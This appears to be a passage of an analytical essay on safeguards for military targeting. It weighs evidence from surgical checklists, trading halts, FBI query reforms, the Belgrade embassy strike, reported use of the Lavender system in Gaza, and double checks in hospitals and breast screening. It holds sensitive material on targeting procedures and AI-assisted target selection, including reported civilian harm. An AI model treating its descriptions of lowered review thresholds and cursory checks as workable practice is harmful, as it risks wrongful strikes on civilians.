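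Several things could explain the difference. Ontario's hospitals started with fewer recorded complications, so they may have had less to gain. The eight hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a research project, whereas Ontario's had to report publicly how often they used it. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly complete use, but Urbach's team worked from records and didn't watch the operations.

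A record of a completed checklist may reveal little about how staff carried it out. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating theatre with the patients' electronic records. The team held a time-out in every operation, and half of the time-outs took 42 seconds or less. The records showed 95% of the time-out items as complete, but the video showed that staff said only 47% of the items aloud. The surgeon usually led the time-out while a nurse ticked the boxes on a computer.

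When someone new joined the team during an operation, nobody repeated the time-out. The video probably understates what the staff checked, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it, and a nurse can see that the instruments are sterile without announcing it. But everyone had agreed to be filmed, so they may have been more careful than usual. The study covers one theatre and is too small to link missed items to harm, but it shows that a hospital can achieve 100% compliance with a pause even when the team skips half the items in it.

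Other research has found mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 studies, including an American study of 6,935 patients. In that study, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections after six other types of surgery did not change significantly, and deaths stayed at about 1%. With seven types of surgery to compare, one large improvement could be due to chance.

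A command that required a time-out before each strike could easily repeat Ontario's problem. Its log might show 1,000 entries with every box ticked, and nobody could tell from the log whether an analyst had opened a recent image of each building.

### Trading halts and the rush to beat them

A stock market circuit breaker stops all trading after prices fall by a set amount, to give investors time to find out what is happening before they sell more. Under a rule that took effect in China in January 2016, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5% and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell through both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. On 7 January it did so again within half an hour of opening, and the regulator withdrew the rule that night.

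China's market-wide trading halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility and speculation, according to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. They also delayed price discovery, the process by which trading settles on a price that reflects the news.

One reason is that people can see a halt coming. Suppose the index has fallen by 4% and an investor is wondering whether to sell. She could normally wait an hour, but if a circuit breaker stops trading at 5%, she may soon be unable to sell, so she sells now. Other investors reason the same way, and their selling brings on the halt they wanted to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect. In China it was probably worse after the first halt, because a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day.

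In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. As the price approached the trigger, volatility rose sharply and trading surged, which made a halt more likely. Their analysis of market data supported these predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related effect in a small group of stocks with daily price ceilings. On one measure, the pull towards those ceilings increased six-fold when the market index came within 3% of the circuit breaker's trigger.

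American exchanges have a similar rule with wider gaps. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% limit stopped trading on four days. The index didn't reach 13% on any of them, and the rule stayed in force. The wider gap may have helped, because investors who returned after the first halt had less reason to fear an immediate second one. It's hard to say whether the halts calmed the market, because no one can observe the same four days without them. Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the model, asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether it had been necessary to stop trading so often during a major fundamental shock.

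Targeting rules could have a magnet effect too. If a target entry locks after 90 days and a review takes two weeks, a commander may decide on day 85 to strike the site before the entry locks. If any batch of more than 50 targets triggers a delay, staff will probably submit batches of 49.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes tying halts to volatility instead of a price level, which reduces the side effects in its model. A command might similarly hold a random one in 20 entries for a closer look, so that nobody could plan around the pause. A market halt stops every trader for the full 15 minutes whatever they learn, but a command could release an entry locked by its review date as soon as an analyst had checked it.

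### Handgun waiting periods

Some American states make people wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. The delay gives anger or a suicidal impulse time to pass. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, estimated the effect from every change in these laws between 1970 and 2014. Their model was, in simplified form:

log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × waiting period + γ × background checks + other factors

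The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect for nationwide changes. The other factors include poverty, alcohol consumption and age. β then measures how much further the death rate changed in states that adopted a waiting period than in states that didn't. The estimate equals 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state.

States that chose to adopt a waiting period might already have been getting safer. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that forced 19 states to introduce a five-day wait from 1994, and again found 17% fewer gun homicides. Homicides by other means did not change significantly in either analysis, so there was no sign that killers switched weapons.

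The evidence is less settled than the matching figures suggest. The Brady Act also required background checks. The model accounts for them, but their estimated effect changed with the specification. The result for the 1990s also depends partly on how researchers classify states. Luca's team classified 16 states differently from an earlier study and says the homicide effect became robust with the new classification. Gun suicides fell by 7–11% in the main analysis, but that finding didn't hold when the model let each state follow its own trend.

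Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, found nearly the opposite pattern, with purchase delays reducing gun suicides by 2–5% and having no statistically significant effect on homicides. Waiting seems likely to have some benefit, but the 17% reduction in homicides shouldn't be treated as established.

The cooling-off mechanism doesn't help much with an outdated target record, which will be just as wrong after five days if nobody looks at it. It's more relevant to strikes that follow an attack on one's own side, such as the mistaken US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which came three days after a bombing at the airport killed 13 American troops. But the crew thought they were stopping another attack, which is when a commander would be least willing to wait.

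### FBI searches under Section 702

The closest parallel to a targeting database is probably the database that FBI staff search under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. The collection also picks up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. FBI staff may search the database for an American's name or phone number only if they have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence.

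For years, many searches didn't meet this standard. Until 2021, a search of the FBI's databases included Section 702 data unless the user chose to leave it out, and some users didn't know they were searching it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) explains that the FBI had chosen this default so that agents wouldn't miss a threat. Users could also search for thousands of names at once in a "batch job". One improper batch job searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

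The FBI's first attempt at a pause, in 2019, was weak. Users had to give a reason before reading the results of a search about an American, but they could pick it from a drop-down list. The surveillance court doubted that picking from a list amounted to a statement of facts. In autumn 2021, the FBI began making users write the reason in their own words. Some found ways to read the results without writing anything, so since September 2023 users have had to enter the reason before the search will run.

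Other changes came in alongside this one. In mid-2021, the FBI reversed the default, so users now have to opt in to search Section 702 data. It also required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and later for all batches. In April 2024, Congress required a lawyer or supervisor to approve every search about an American, except when there was a threat of death or serious injury.

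The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and to less than 1% in the year after the 2024 law. In that last year, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches about Americans and found that 68 failed. Of those 68, 37 were typing errors and 18 lacked enough facts to justify the search.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General didn't try to work out how much each reform contributed, because so many came in so quickly. The lawyers had also seen only a fraction of the searches in earlier years, so the rates aren't fully comparable. The effect on batches is clearer, because reviews found tens of thousands of improper searches from batches run between 2019 and 2021, but only two after the FBI required approval for every batch.

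### Did the FBI really search less?

The number of reported searches about Americans fell even more than the failure rate. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* gives the earlier figures, and the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives the second figure for 2022. The later figures also appear in the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies.

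| Year | Reported searches about Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | every search |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | every search |
| 2022 | 119,383 | each search term once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | each term once, with some searches missing |
| 2025 | 7,413 | each term once, with some searches missing |

Much of the first drop had little to do with agents thinking harder. The government said at the time that about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches were for possible victims of foreign hackers. Excluding those, searches fell from about 1.5 million to 200,000. The new default probably explains a good part of the remaining drop, because it prevented searches that nobody meant to run.

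The new counting method lowered the 2022 figure by about 40%. Just Security places this change between the 2022 and 2023 figures, but ODNI says it began with the 2022 count. If ODNI is right, the change doesn't explain the later fall from 119,383 to 5,518.

A drop in batch searches explains some of that later fall. The FBI ran 62 batches in the year to November 2023 and 13 in the following year. If a batch of 50 names includes one American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches about Americans.

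Some of the remaining searches may have moved elsewhere. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI staff were using a filter to find people who had been in contact with a foreign target and to read their messages. The FBI hadn't treated this as searching, so it hadn't counted these searches or applied the new rules to them. The lawyers told the court that they lacked the historical data to check whether the searches had been proper. The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025.

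The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says a classified court opinion from 2026 reportedly found the FBI using another, similar filter. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the court had ordered agencies to re-engineer such tools. Nobody outside the government knows how many searches went through these tools, so it is unclear how much of the fall is real.

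The real part of the decline may include searches that agents should have made. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the Inspector General that they were very worried about missing threats, and FBI employees said "audit fatigue" had made some staff less willing to search the data at all. Some requests involving politicians or journalists waited weeks or months for approval. A targeting staff that feared discipline for every typing error might likewise stop nominating lawful targets, including some that threaten its own troops.

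The FBI rarely used the emergency exception to the rule on batches. Between March 2022 and May 2025, it recorded 243 batches and used the exception for three. Commanders in a war would face more emergencies, but the figures show that an exception can stay rare when staff have to record each use and a lawyer reads the record afterwards.

### Would a targeting staff use the pause?

A targeting staff has stronger reasons to skip a pause than a surgical team does. A surgical time-out takes less than a minute, and the patient who would suffer from a mistake is on the table. A commander who skips a recheck may gain hours on the first day of a war, and the people in the targeted building are far away and can't object. Reminders to be careful probably won't outweigh these incentives. The FBI's new default suggests a better approach, because users who did nothing no longer searched the data. If old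 entries dropped off the strike list automatically, staff would have to do extra work to attack them.

The value of a pause also depends on whether people learn anything during it. In a good surgical time-out, staff share facts that they already have individually. The nurse may have read the consent form, for example, while the anaesthetist knows about an allergy. The waiting period before a handgun sale gave the police time for a background check. A trading halt offers less, since 15 minutes may pass without any news.

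The people developing the target for the Minab strike needed something like the time-out, because an analyst's note about the site had reportedly never reached them. During the pause, they would have had to hear from whoever held that note, the latest image and the no-strike list, since rereading their own folder would not have helped.

Finally, someone has to be able to see when staff skip the pause. Everyone knows when an exchange stops trading, and a gun dealer who hands over a weapon early leaves a dated record of the sale. In Copenhagen, only the video revealed the missing items. Justice Department lawyers can read the reasons the FBI records for its searches, but they didn't discover the filter that left no such record until August 2024. Targeting is secret, so outsiders would be even less likely to notice a similar gap. An auditor would need to trace each strike back to its check,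 because the log of checks would omit any target that had skipped the check.

The log should also include refusals. The FBI's former deputy director said he had turned down several sensitive searches, but the FBI keeps no record of requests he didn't approve, so the Inspector General couldn't examine them. Similarly, a command that recorded only approved targets could not show whether its pause had ever stopped a wrong strike.

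## When do several layers of checking catch an error that one would miss?

An armed force can have several people check the same target. The less these reviewers share data, methods, incentives and superiors, the more independent their checks are and the more the extra checks add.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose each check misses 20% of the wrong entries on a target list. If two checks are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first let through, so 4% of the errors get past both. A third independent check cuts this to 0.8%.

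Now suppose that half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as an old record. These misses, 10% of all the errors, get past every check. The other half are each reviewer's own slips, which also account for 10%. Two reviewers both slip on the same entry only 1% of the time, so together the two checks miss 11% of the errors. A third check reduces this only to about 10%.

The general formula is:

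share of errors missed by all n checks = βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

Here q is the share of errors that a single check misses, and β is the fraction of those misses that have a shared cause. Engineers use a similar "beta factor" to estimate how often a machine and its backup will fail together. The table gives the results when q is 20%.

| Misses with a shared cause (β) | One check | Two checks | Three checks | Five checks |
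|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| A tenth | 20% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| A quarter | 20% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Half | 20% | 11% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If two checks share half their misses, making them independent enough to share only a quarter raises the proportion of errors caught by nearly four percentage points, while adding a third check of the same kind raises it by less than one.

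For simplicity, the formula assumes that all checks are equally good, that one objection is enough to stop a target, and that a shared cause defeats every check, including any new one. Adding the two terms slightly understates the total, by about 0.1 percentage points in the example with two checks.

A more doubtful assumption is that reviewers stay as careful when they know someone else will also look. If two independent reviewers each relaxed enough to miss 45% of errors, together they would miss about 20%, the same as one careful reviewer.

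The value of β also depends on the type of error. Two people will rarely mistype the same digit of a coordinate, but they may easily trust the same outdated record. A command's layers could therefore work well against typing errors but hardly at all against outdated records.

Extra layers also delay correct targets. Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and each check independently flags 5% of the 950 correct ones. Two checks would delay about 93 correct targets, and three would delay about 135. If the checks share half their misses, the third would catch an average of 0.5 more errors and delay about 43 more correct targets.

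### What two checks can share

Targeting checks can share at least five things, and each lets a different kind of mistake through.

| What both checks share | A mistake that could pass both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Database | An old entry still lists a clinic as a storehouse | One reviewer starts from public maps, aid groups' lists or people who know the town |
| Imagery | The picture is older than the clinic, or shows only its roof | One reviewer uses a later image, a photograph from the street or intercepted calls |
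| AI model | The software labels every building with loading doors as a storehouse | One reviewer works from images without labels |
| Superior | Both reviewers answer to a colonel who wants a long list | One reviewer reports to an office that gains nothing from more strikes |
| Deadline | Both reviewers skim because the list is due that evening | One review takes place weeks earlier, and unfinished entries drop off the list |

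The US agencies that vet targets answer to different superiors, but if they all start from the same record, their votes are less independent than they seem.

The second reviewer should also not see the first reviewer's verdict. Someone who reads "storehouse, confirmed" will tend to look for signs of a storehouse. It would be better to give the second reviewer only the coordinates and ask what is there. This takes longer, because the second reviewer can't build on the first one's work, and consulting more people makes it harder to keep a target secret. A command might reserve this kind of review for fixed targets in towns, where there is usually time and a mistake could kill many people.

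### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The crew hit the building they were aiming at, but the coordinates were wrong, as CIA director George Tenet told a House committee in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an office that supported the Yugoslav military. It was the only target the CIA picked in the 11-week campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). The agency didn't normally assemble target nominations alone, and the officers who assembled this one had no written procedure to follow.

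They knew the street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but an air attack requires precise coordinates. They consulted maps from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none marked the directorate's building or correctly showed where the embassy now stood. An officer then used intersection and resection, land navigation methods that estimate a position from known points and are too imprecise for aiming bombs. The building the officer settled on was the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

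Staff ran the coordinates through several databases to look for protected buildings nearby. Any database that showed an embassy at that spot would have exposed the error, but the embassy had moved in 1996, and every database that listed it still had the old site, some four miles away. Satellite images didn't help either, because they showed no flags or seals on the building.

At three CIA meetings to review the nomination, nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The target folder didn't include the method or any doubts about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was right. Their database check only compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with the information an analyst at the national mapping agency had entered. Tenet called this process circular and said it left the review open to "a single point of data base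 failure".

The Belgrade target passed five reviews, counting the three meetings and the two headquarters, but all five accepted one officer's estimate of the location. A sixth review of the same folder would probably have passed it too. If five checks were independent and each missed 20% of errors, only about one error in 3,000 would get past all of them.

The planners who estimated civilian harm also relied on that location. Testifying alongside Tenet, John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said that planners had noticed a sports facility near the target and timed the attack for midnight partly so that the facility would be empty. Although they tried to protect people nearby, nobody had established who was inside the target.

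Other officials could have corrected the mistake. Some CIA employees knew where the embassy was, US officials had visited it there, and a 1997 report gave its correct address. But nobody consulted those employees about the target, and nobody had entered the address in the database. Tenet said, fairly, that nobody preparing a strike on a different building would reasonably have asked where the embassy was. But a reviewer could have asked what stood at those coordinates without thinking of the embassy, and someone who had served in Belgrade could have answered.

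One intelligence officer did raise a doubt. Targeting wasn't part of his job, and he had heard about the nomination by chance, but he remembered seeing information a few years earlier that placed the directorate a block away. On 4 May, three days before the strike, he phoned an officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support him, but he didn't manage to pass it on before he left for a training course.

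When he returned on Friday afternoon, he learned that the building was on the list for that night. He couldn't reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday, and a second officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way. People in Europe later said they had thought he meant the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. His doubt never reached a senior manager who might have stopped the strike.

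This officer was the most independent check in the process. He had his own source, worked outside the targeting chain and had no stake in the nomination. But he had no power to stop the strike, so he wasn't a verification layer in the full sense. A rule that locked the entry as soon as anyone reported an unresolved discrepancy would have given him until Friday to settle the matter. Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that even if the officer had stopped the bombing, that wouldn't have shown that the system worked, because he had become involved almost by accident.

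Tenet had an obvious interest in presenting the attack as a series of honest mistakes, and he rejected speculation that it was deliberate. Porter Goss, the committee's chairman, said the committee had done its own interviews with the officer who made the calls and the people who took them, and that the episode looked like simple miscommunication.

After the strike, US agencies promised to report whenever a foreign embassy moved. Hamre said that folders for targets in cities would also have to state how analysts had located the building and how confident they were. With that information, the later reviewers would have known what to recheck, though they still wouldn't have been independent. Similarly, in Minab, an analyst's knowledge of the site reportedly never reached the people developing the target.

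### How Israeli officers reviewed Lavender's targets

An independent check is no use if it tests the wrong thing. Something like this reportedly happened with Lavender, Israel's system for marking suspected fighters in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers involved in using AI to find targets. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people.

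The officers said that, about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand. They found Lavender was right about 90% of them, and the army then approved its general use. From then on, staff didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

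Abraham later said in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that, apart from the limit on expected civilian deaths, this was the only supervision for many months.

Checking that a target was male would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake. But the officers also described errors involving police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. A male civil defence worker would pass the check every time. The check therefore missed close to 100% of these errors, even if it didn't depend on the software at all.

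The sample was a sensible way to estimate how often Lavender was wrong, but it couldn't identify the errors among the entries that weren't checked. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked by mistake. The real number could be higher. The sample reportedly tested affiliation with Hamas, which also has civilian branches, so a person who wasn't a fighter could still count as correctly identified. One senior officer said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower ratings, and that broader definitions brought in police and civil defence workers. A sample taken at a higher threshold can't establish the error rate among people added when the threshold is lowered.

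Two of the officers defended the approach. One said there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant, so the army had to accept a margin of error. The senior officer trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument supports using software as one of several checks, because grief and anger after the attack of 7 October could have affected every human reviewer at once, and software has no such feelings. It doesn't justify dropping the examination of the evidence.

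Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At thirty minutes each, it takes 18,500 hours, or about 15 days for 100 analysts working twelve-hour shifts. Half an hour might still be too short to establish whether someone is a fighter, but a force that did not plan to bomb thousands of homes in the first weeks could have made time for these longer reviews.

### The Israeli military's account

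The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this description in a reply to the Guardian, denying that it uses AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

A longer description from the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, also covers the Gospel, the tool that proposes buildings and other objects. An analyst must examine the basis of each suggestion and decide whether the object is a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike after considering legal and other advice. Neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

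These three layers after the software may share much of their evidence. The IDF says the analyst considers the sources behind the Gospel's suggestion, and additional sources "to the extent" that they are relevant. It also says its tools draw on intelligence that analysts have already assessed and categorised. If an earlier analyst had wrongly recorded a building as a weapons store, the Gospel might propose it as a target for that reason, and the next analyst might confirm it from the same report.

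The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did, especially in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if staff didn't follow the procedures under pressure, much as surgical teams record checks they never said aloud.

The accounts contradict each other, though, on whether the army used software to predict who was a militant. Abraham supports the officers' account with footage of a 2023 lecture in which the commander of a military AI centre described a system, first used in 2021, that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. The commander said that staff set the threshold and people made the final decisions.

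Outsiders can't resolve the dispute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, argues that nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems. Human Rights Watch said in *Gaza* that it could not document how far the military combined these tools with other intelligence. A log of how long each analyst spent on a target and which sources they opened would resolve much of the dispute. The IDF has published no such log, and the officers' estimates of their own review times are weaker evidence.

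### The triage trap

Even careful reviewers can judge only what reaches them. In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes what happens when software decides which options a commander sees. The commander can only approve or reject the option on the screen, because the others never appear. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people see several options and give too much weight to the one the machine recommends.

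Suppose the software gives a building a 70% chance of being a storehouse and a 30% chance of being a clinic, but displays only "storehouse". The analyst confirms that trucks come and go, the lawyer confirms that an enemy storehouse is a lawful target, and the commander approves the strike. Each may have answered their own question correctly, but nobody looked for patients. Leaving out "clinic" affects all three checks, so adding a fourth person who relies on the same screen would do little good.

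The software can also hide less harmful choices. If it ranks targets by speed and military value, it may leave out a bridge, even though striking it would achieve the same purpose as striking a storehouse near homes. Reviewers might correctly conclude that striking the storehouse is lawful without knowing that the bridge was an option.

Talbert describes an exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was watching video from a hotel when a role-player left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise. The system gave that camera low priority and promoted better matches elsewhere. Another sensor later suggested that the man had left, so an analyst rewound the video and recognised his uneven walk. The AI had not technically malfunctioned, and the team needed a separate source to discover the mistake. This is one participant's anecdote, so it doesn't show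 how common the problem is.

People filtered information for commanders long before AI. The target folder for Belgrade presented one location as fact, and reviewers had no sign that another was possible. Software can do the same for thousands of targets, and its users may not know what it has left out.

Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. He also proposes that different people find a target and authorise the strike, that analysts record a judgement before they see the software's confidence score, and that the person authorising a strike give a one-sentence reason. Hiding the score is a weaker safeguard than hiding the recommendation, because the analyst would still see how the software has classified a building.

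These measures take time and staff, as Talbert acknowledges, and some would be impractical in missile defence. People under pressure may also treat the written reason as a formality. If every entry comes with five possible explanations, reviewers will probably skim them. A command could require the software to show a protected use, such as a school or clinic, whenever it can't confidently rule one out, and keep the display simple otherwise.

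### Does a second AI model count as another layer?

A second model could check 1,000 entries quickly, without the fatigue or reluctance to contradict a senior officer that can affect human reviewers. But it would be a poor safeguard if it used the same database as the first model or was trained on the same labelled images. If both models rely on the same outdated record, for example, they can agree with high confidence and both be wrong. Buying the second model from a different company wouldn't guarantee independence, since both companies might have trained their models on similar images.

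A command could measure how often two models miss the same errors by giving both models 100 entries that it knows are wrong. If each model misses 20 and their misses are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they have 11 in common, about half of each model's misses probably have a shared cause. For the test to be useful, the 100 entries would have to resemble the mistakes that occur on real lists.

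A second model is more likely to help if it does a different job with different information. It could compare images from several years and look for new fences or entrances, or search public maps and websites for a school at the same address. Asking it to classify the same photograph as the first model would add much less.

Human pressure can also affect a model through its settings. According to the officers, the army lowered Lavender's threshold when commanders wanted more targets. A command that controlled both models' thresholds could loosen both at once. An office outside the command should therefore set the second model's threshold and approve any change to it.

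Analysts might also check less themselves once two models agree. Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in operations centres. If analysts stop opening the evidence because of a second model, the command has replaced a human check with one that may share the first model's errors. To avoid this, a command could let the second model lock an entry but never clear one. Its mistakes would then take up analysts' time, and a person would still have to examine every target before a strike.

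## What have second checks achieved in hospitals and nuclear warning?

There are no published figures on how many errors second checks catch in targeting cells. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where nurses check each other's drug doses, two radiologists read the same X-ray, and computers warn doctors about risky prescriptions. The evidence from nuclear warning is limited to a few incidents, but in each, officers had only minutes to work out that their screens were wrong.

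### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a dose before the patient gets it, at least for risky drugs such as opioids and insulin. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second the answer, and the second confirms it.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) found 13 studies with usable numbers and rated only three as good. In one, observers watched nurses in a Finnish hospital give 1,058 doses, and the odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses checked. In another, researchers planted errors in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Nurses doing a double check caught the wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for those doing a single check, and the wrong drug 100% of the time,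 compared with 54%. But the double-checkers were handling insulin and the others a sedative, so the double-checkers may have been more careful because of the drug. The third good study recorded only how often nurses did the checks.

The largest trial covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards. Recorded errors were 2.98 per 1,000 doses when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, a difference of about one error in every 1,200 doses. The trial probably missed most errors, though. It relied partly on staff to report their own mistakes, and studies elsewhere find errors in 20–25% of doses.

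Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to show that double checks reduce errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, accepted in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that good studies were scarce, but still favoured using the checks selectively. ECRI, another patient-safety organisation, counts the simulation's wrong-drug result as evidence for double checks.

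In a later and much larger observational study, nurses hardly ever did the independent checks their hospital required. Johanna Westbrook, who led the study, describes it in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026). Her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in an Australian children's hospital. The hospital required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, but only 1% of those checks were independent. In 93% of cases, the nurses shared information while checking. There were 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses completed the required double check and 71 when they skipped it or left it incomplete.

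Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Her article leaves out the result that best supports this. When a second check was optional, there were 29 errors per 100 doses if nurses chose to do it and 37 if they didn't. Nurses may have asked for help when they felt unsure, which is when a colleague is most useful. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful.

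In 2026, her team reported a simulation in which 82 nurses looked for planted errors, alone and in pairs whose members had to check independently of each other. Single nurses caught 66% of the errors and pairs caught 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have caught about 89%. Westbrook emphasises that individual nurses found fewer errors when they worked in a pair, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Pairs still found more errors overall, but only experienced nurses clearly benefited. Their detection rate rose from 63% alone to 83% in pairs, while the rate for nurses with less than five years' experience fell from 73% to 67%, a drop that could be due to chance. Nurses also told the researchers that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

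An American pediatric intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, reported errors, deaths and lengths of stay didn't rise. This is some evidence that the checks had little effect, although reported errors are a poor measure of all errors.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms, or the lack of a free colleague. Some junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. In a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time but the dose calculation only 30%. The calculation takes the most effort to repeat, and it's where a second person working independently could help most. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems got nurses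 to do more checks, but that doesn't show that the nurses caught more errors.

A rule requiring two signatures on a target folder would probably produce primed checks too, because the second signer would naturally review the folder by reading what the first analyst wrote.

### Two readers and one mammogram

Radiologists can more easily keep their checks independent, since each can record a verdict before seeing the other's. In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle difficult cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Even so, the programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

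Many of the missed cancers may have been impossible to see. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women diagnosed with cancer after a normal result. Radiologists found visible signs in 37 cases and nothing in the other 82, even though they knew that cancer had followed. A third or fourth reader could therefore have helped only in those 37 cases.

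The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of the second reading. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so their readings weren't independent of it.

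Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and either before the next screening or within two years of the last screening.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
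|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. But the researchers aimed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and they did. The radiologists also had 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

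The higher share of cancers found at screening may overstate the benefit of AI. Based on the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 65 may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm.

A command could similarly use software to choose which target entries get a second analyst, but the score would have to estimate the chance that an entry is wrong, not just how closely a building resembles a storehouse. AI can also serve as an extra reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial described in *AI software as a third reader*, two radiologists read the images without seeing the software's results, and a high AI score could send a case to the consensus conference even if both had passed it. The three readings together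 did better than the conventional method.

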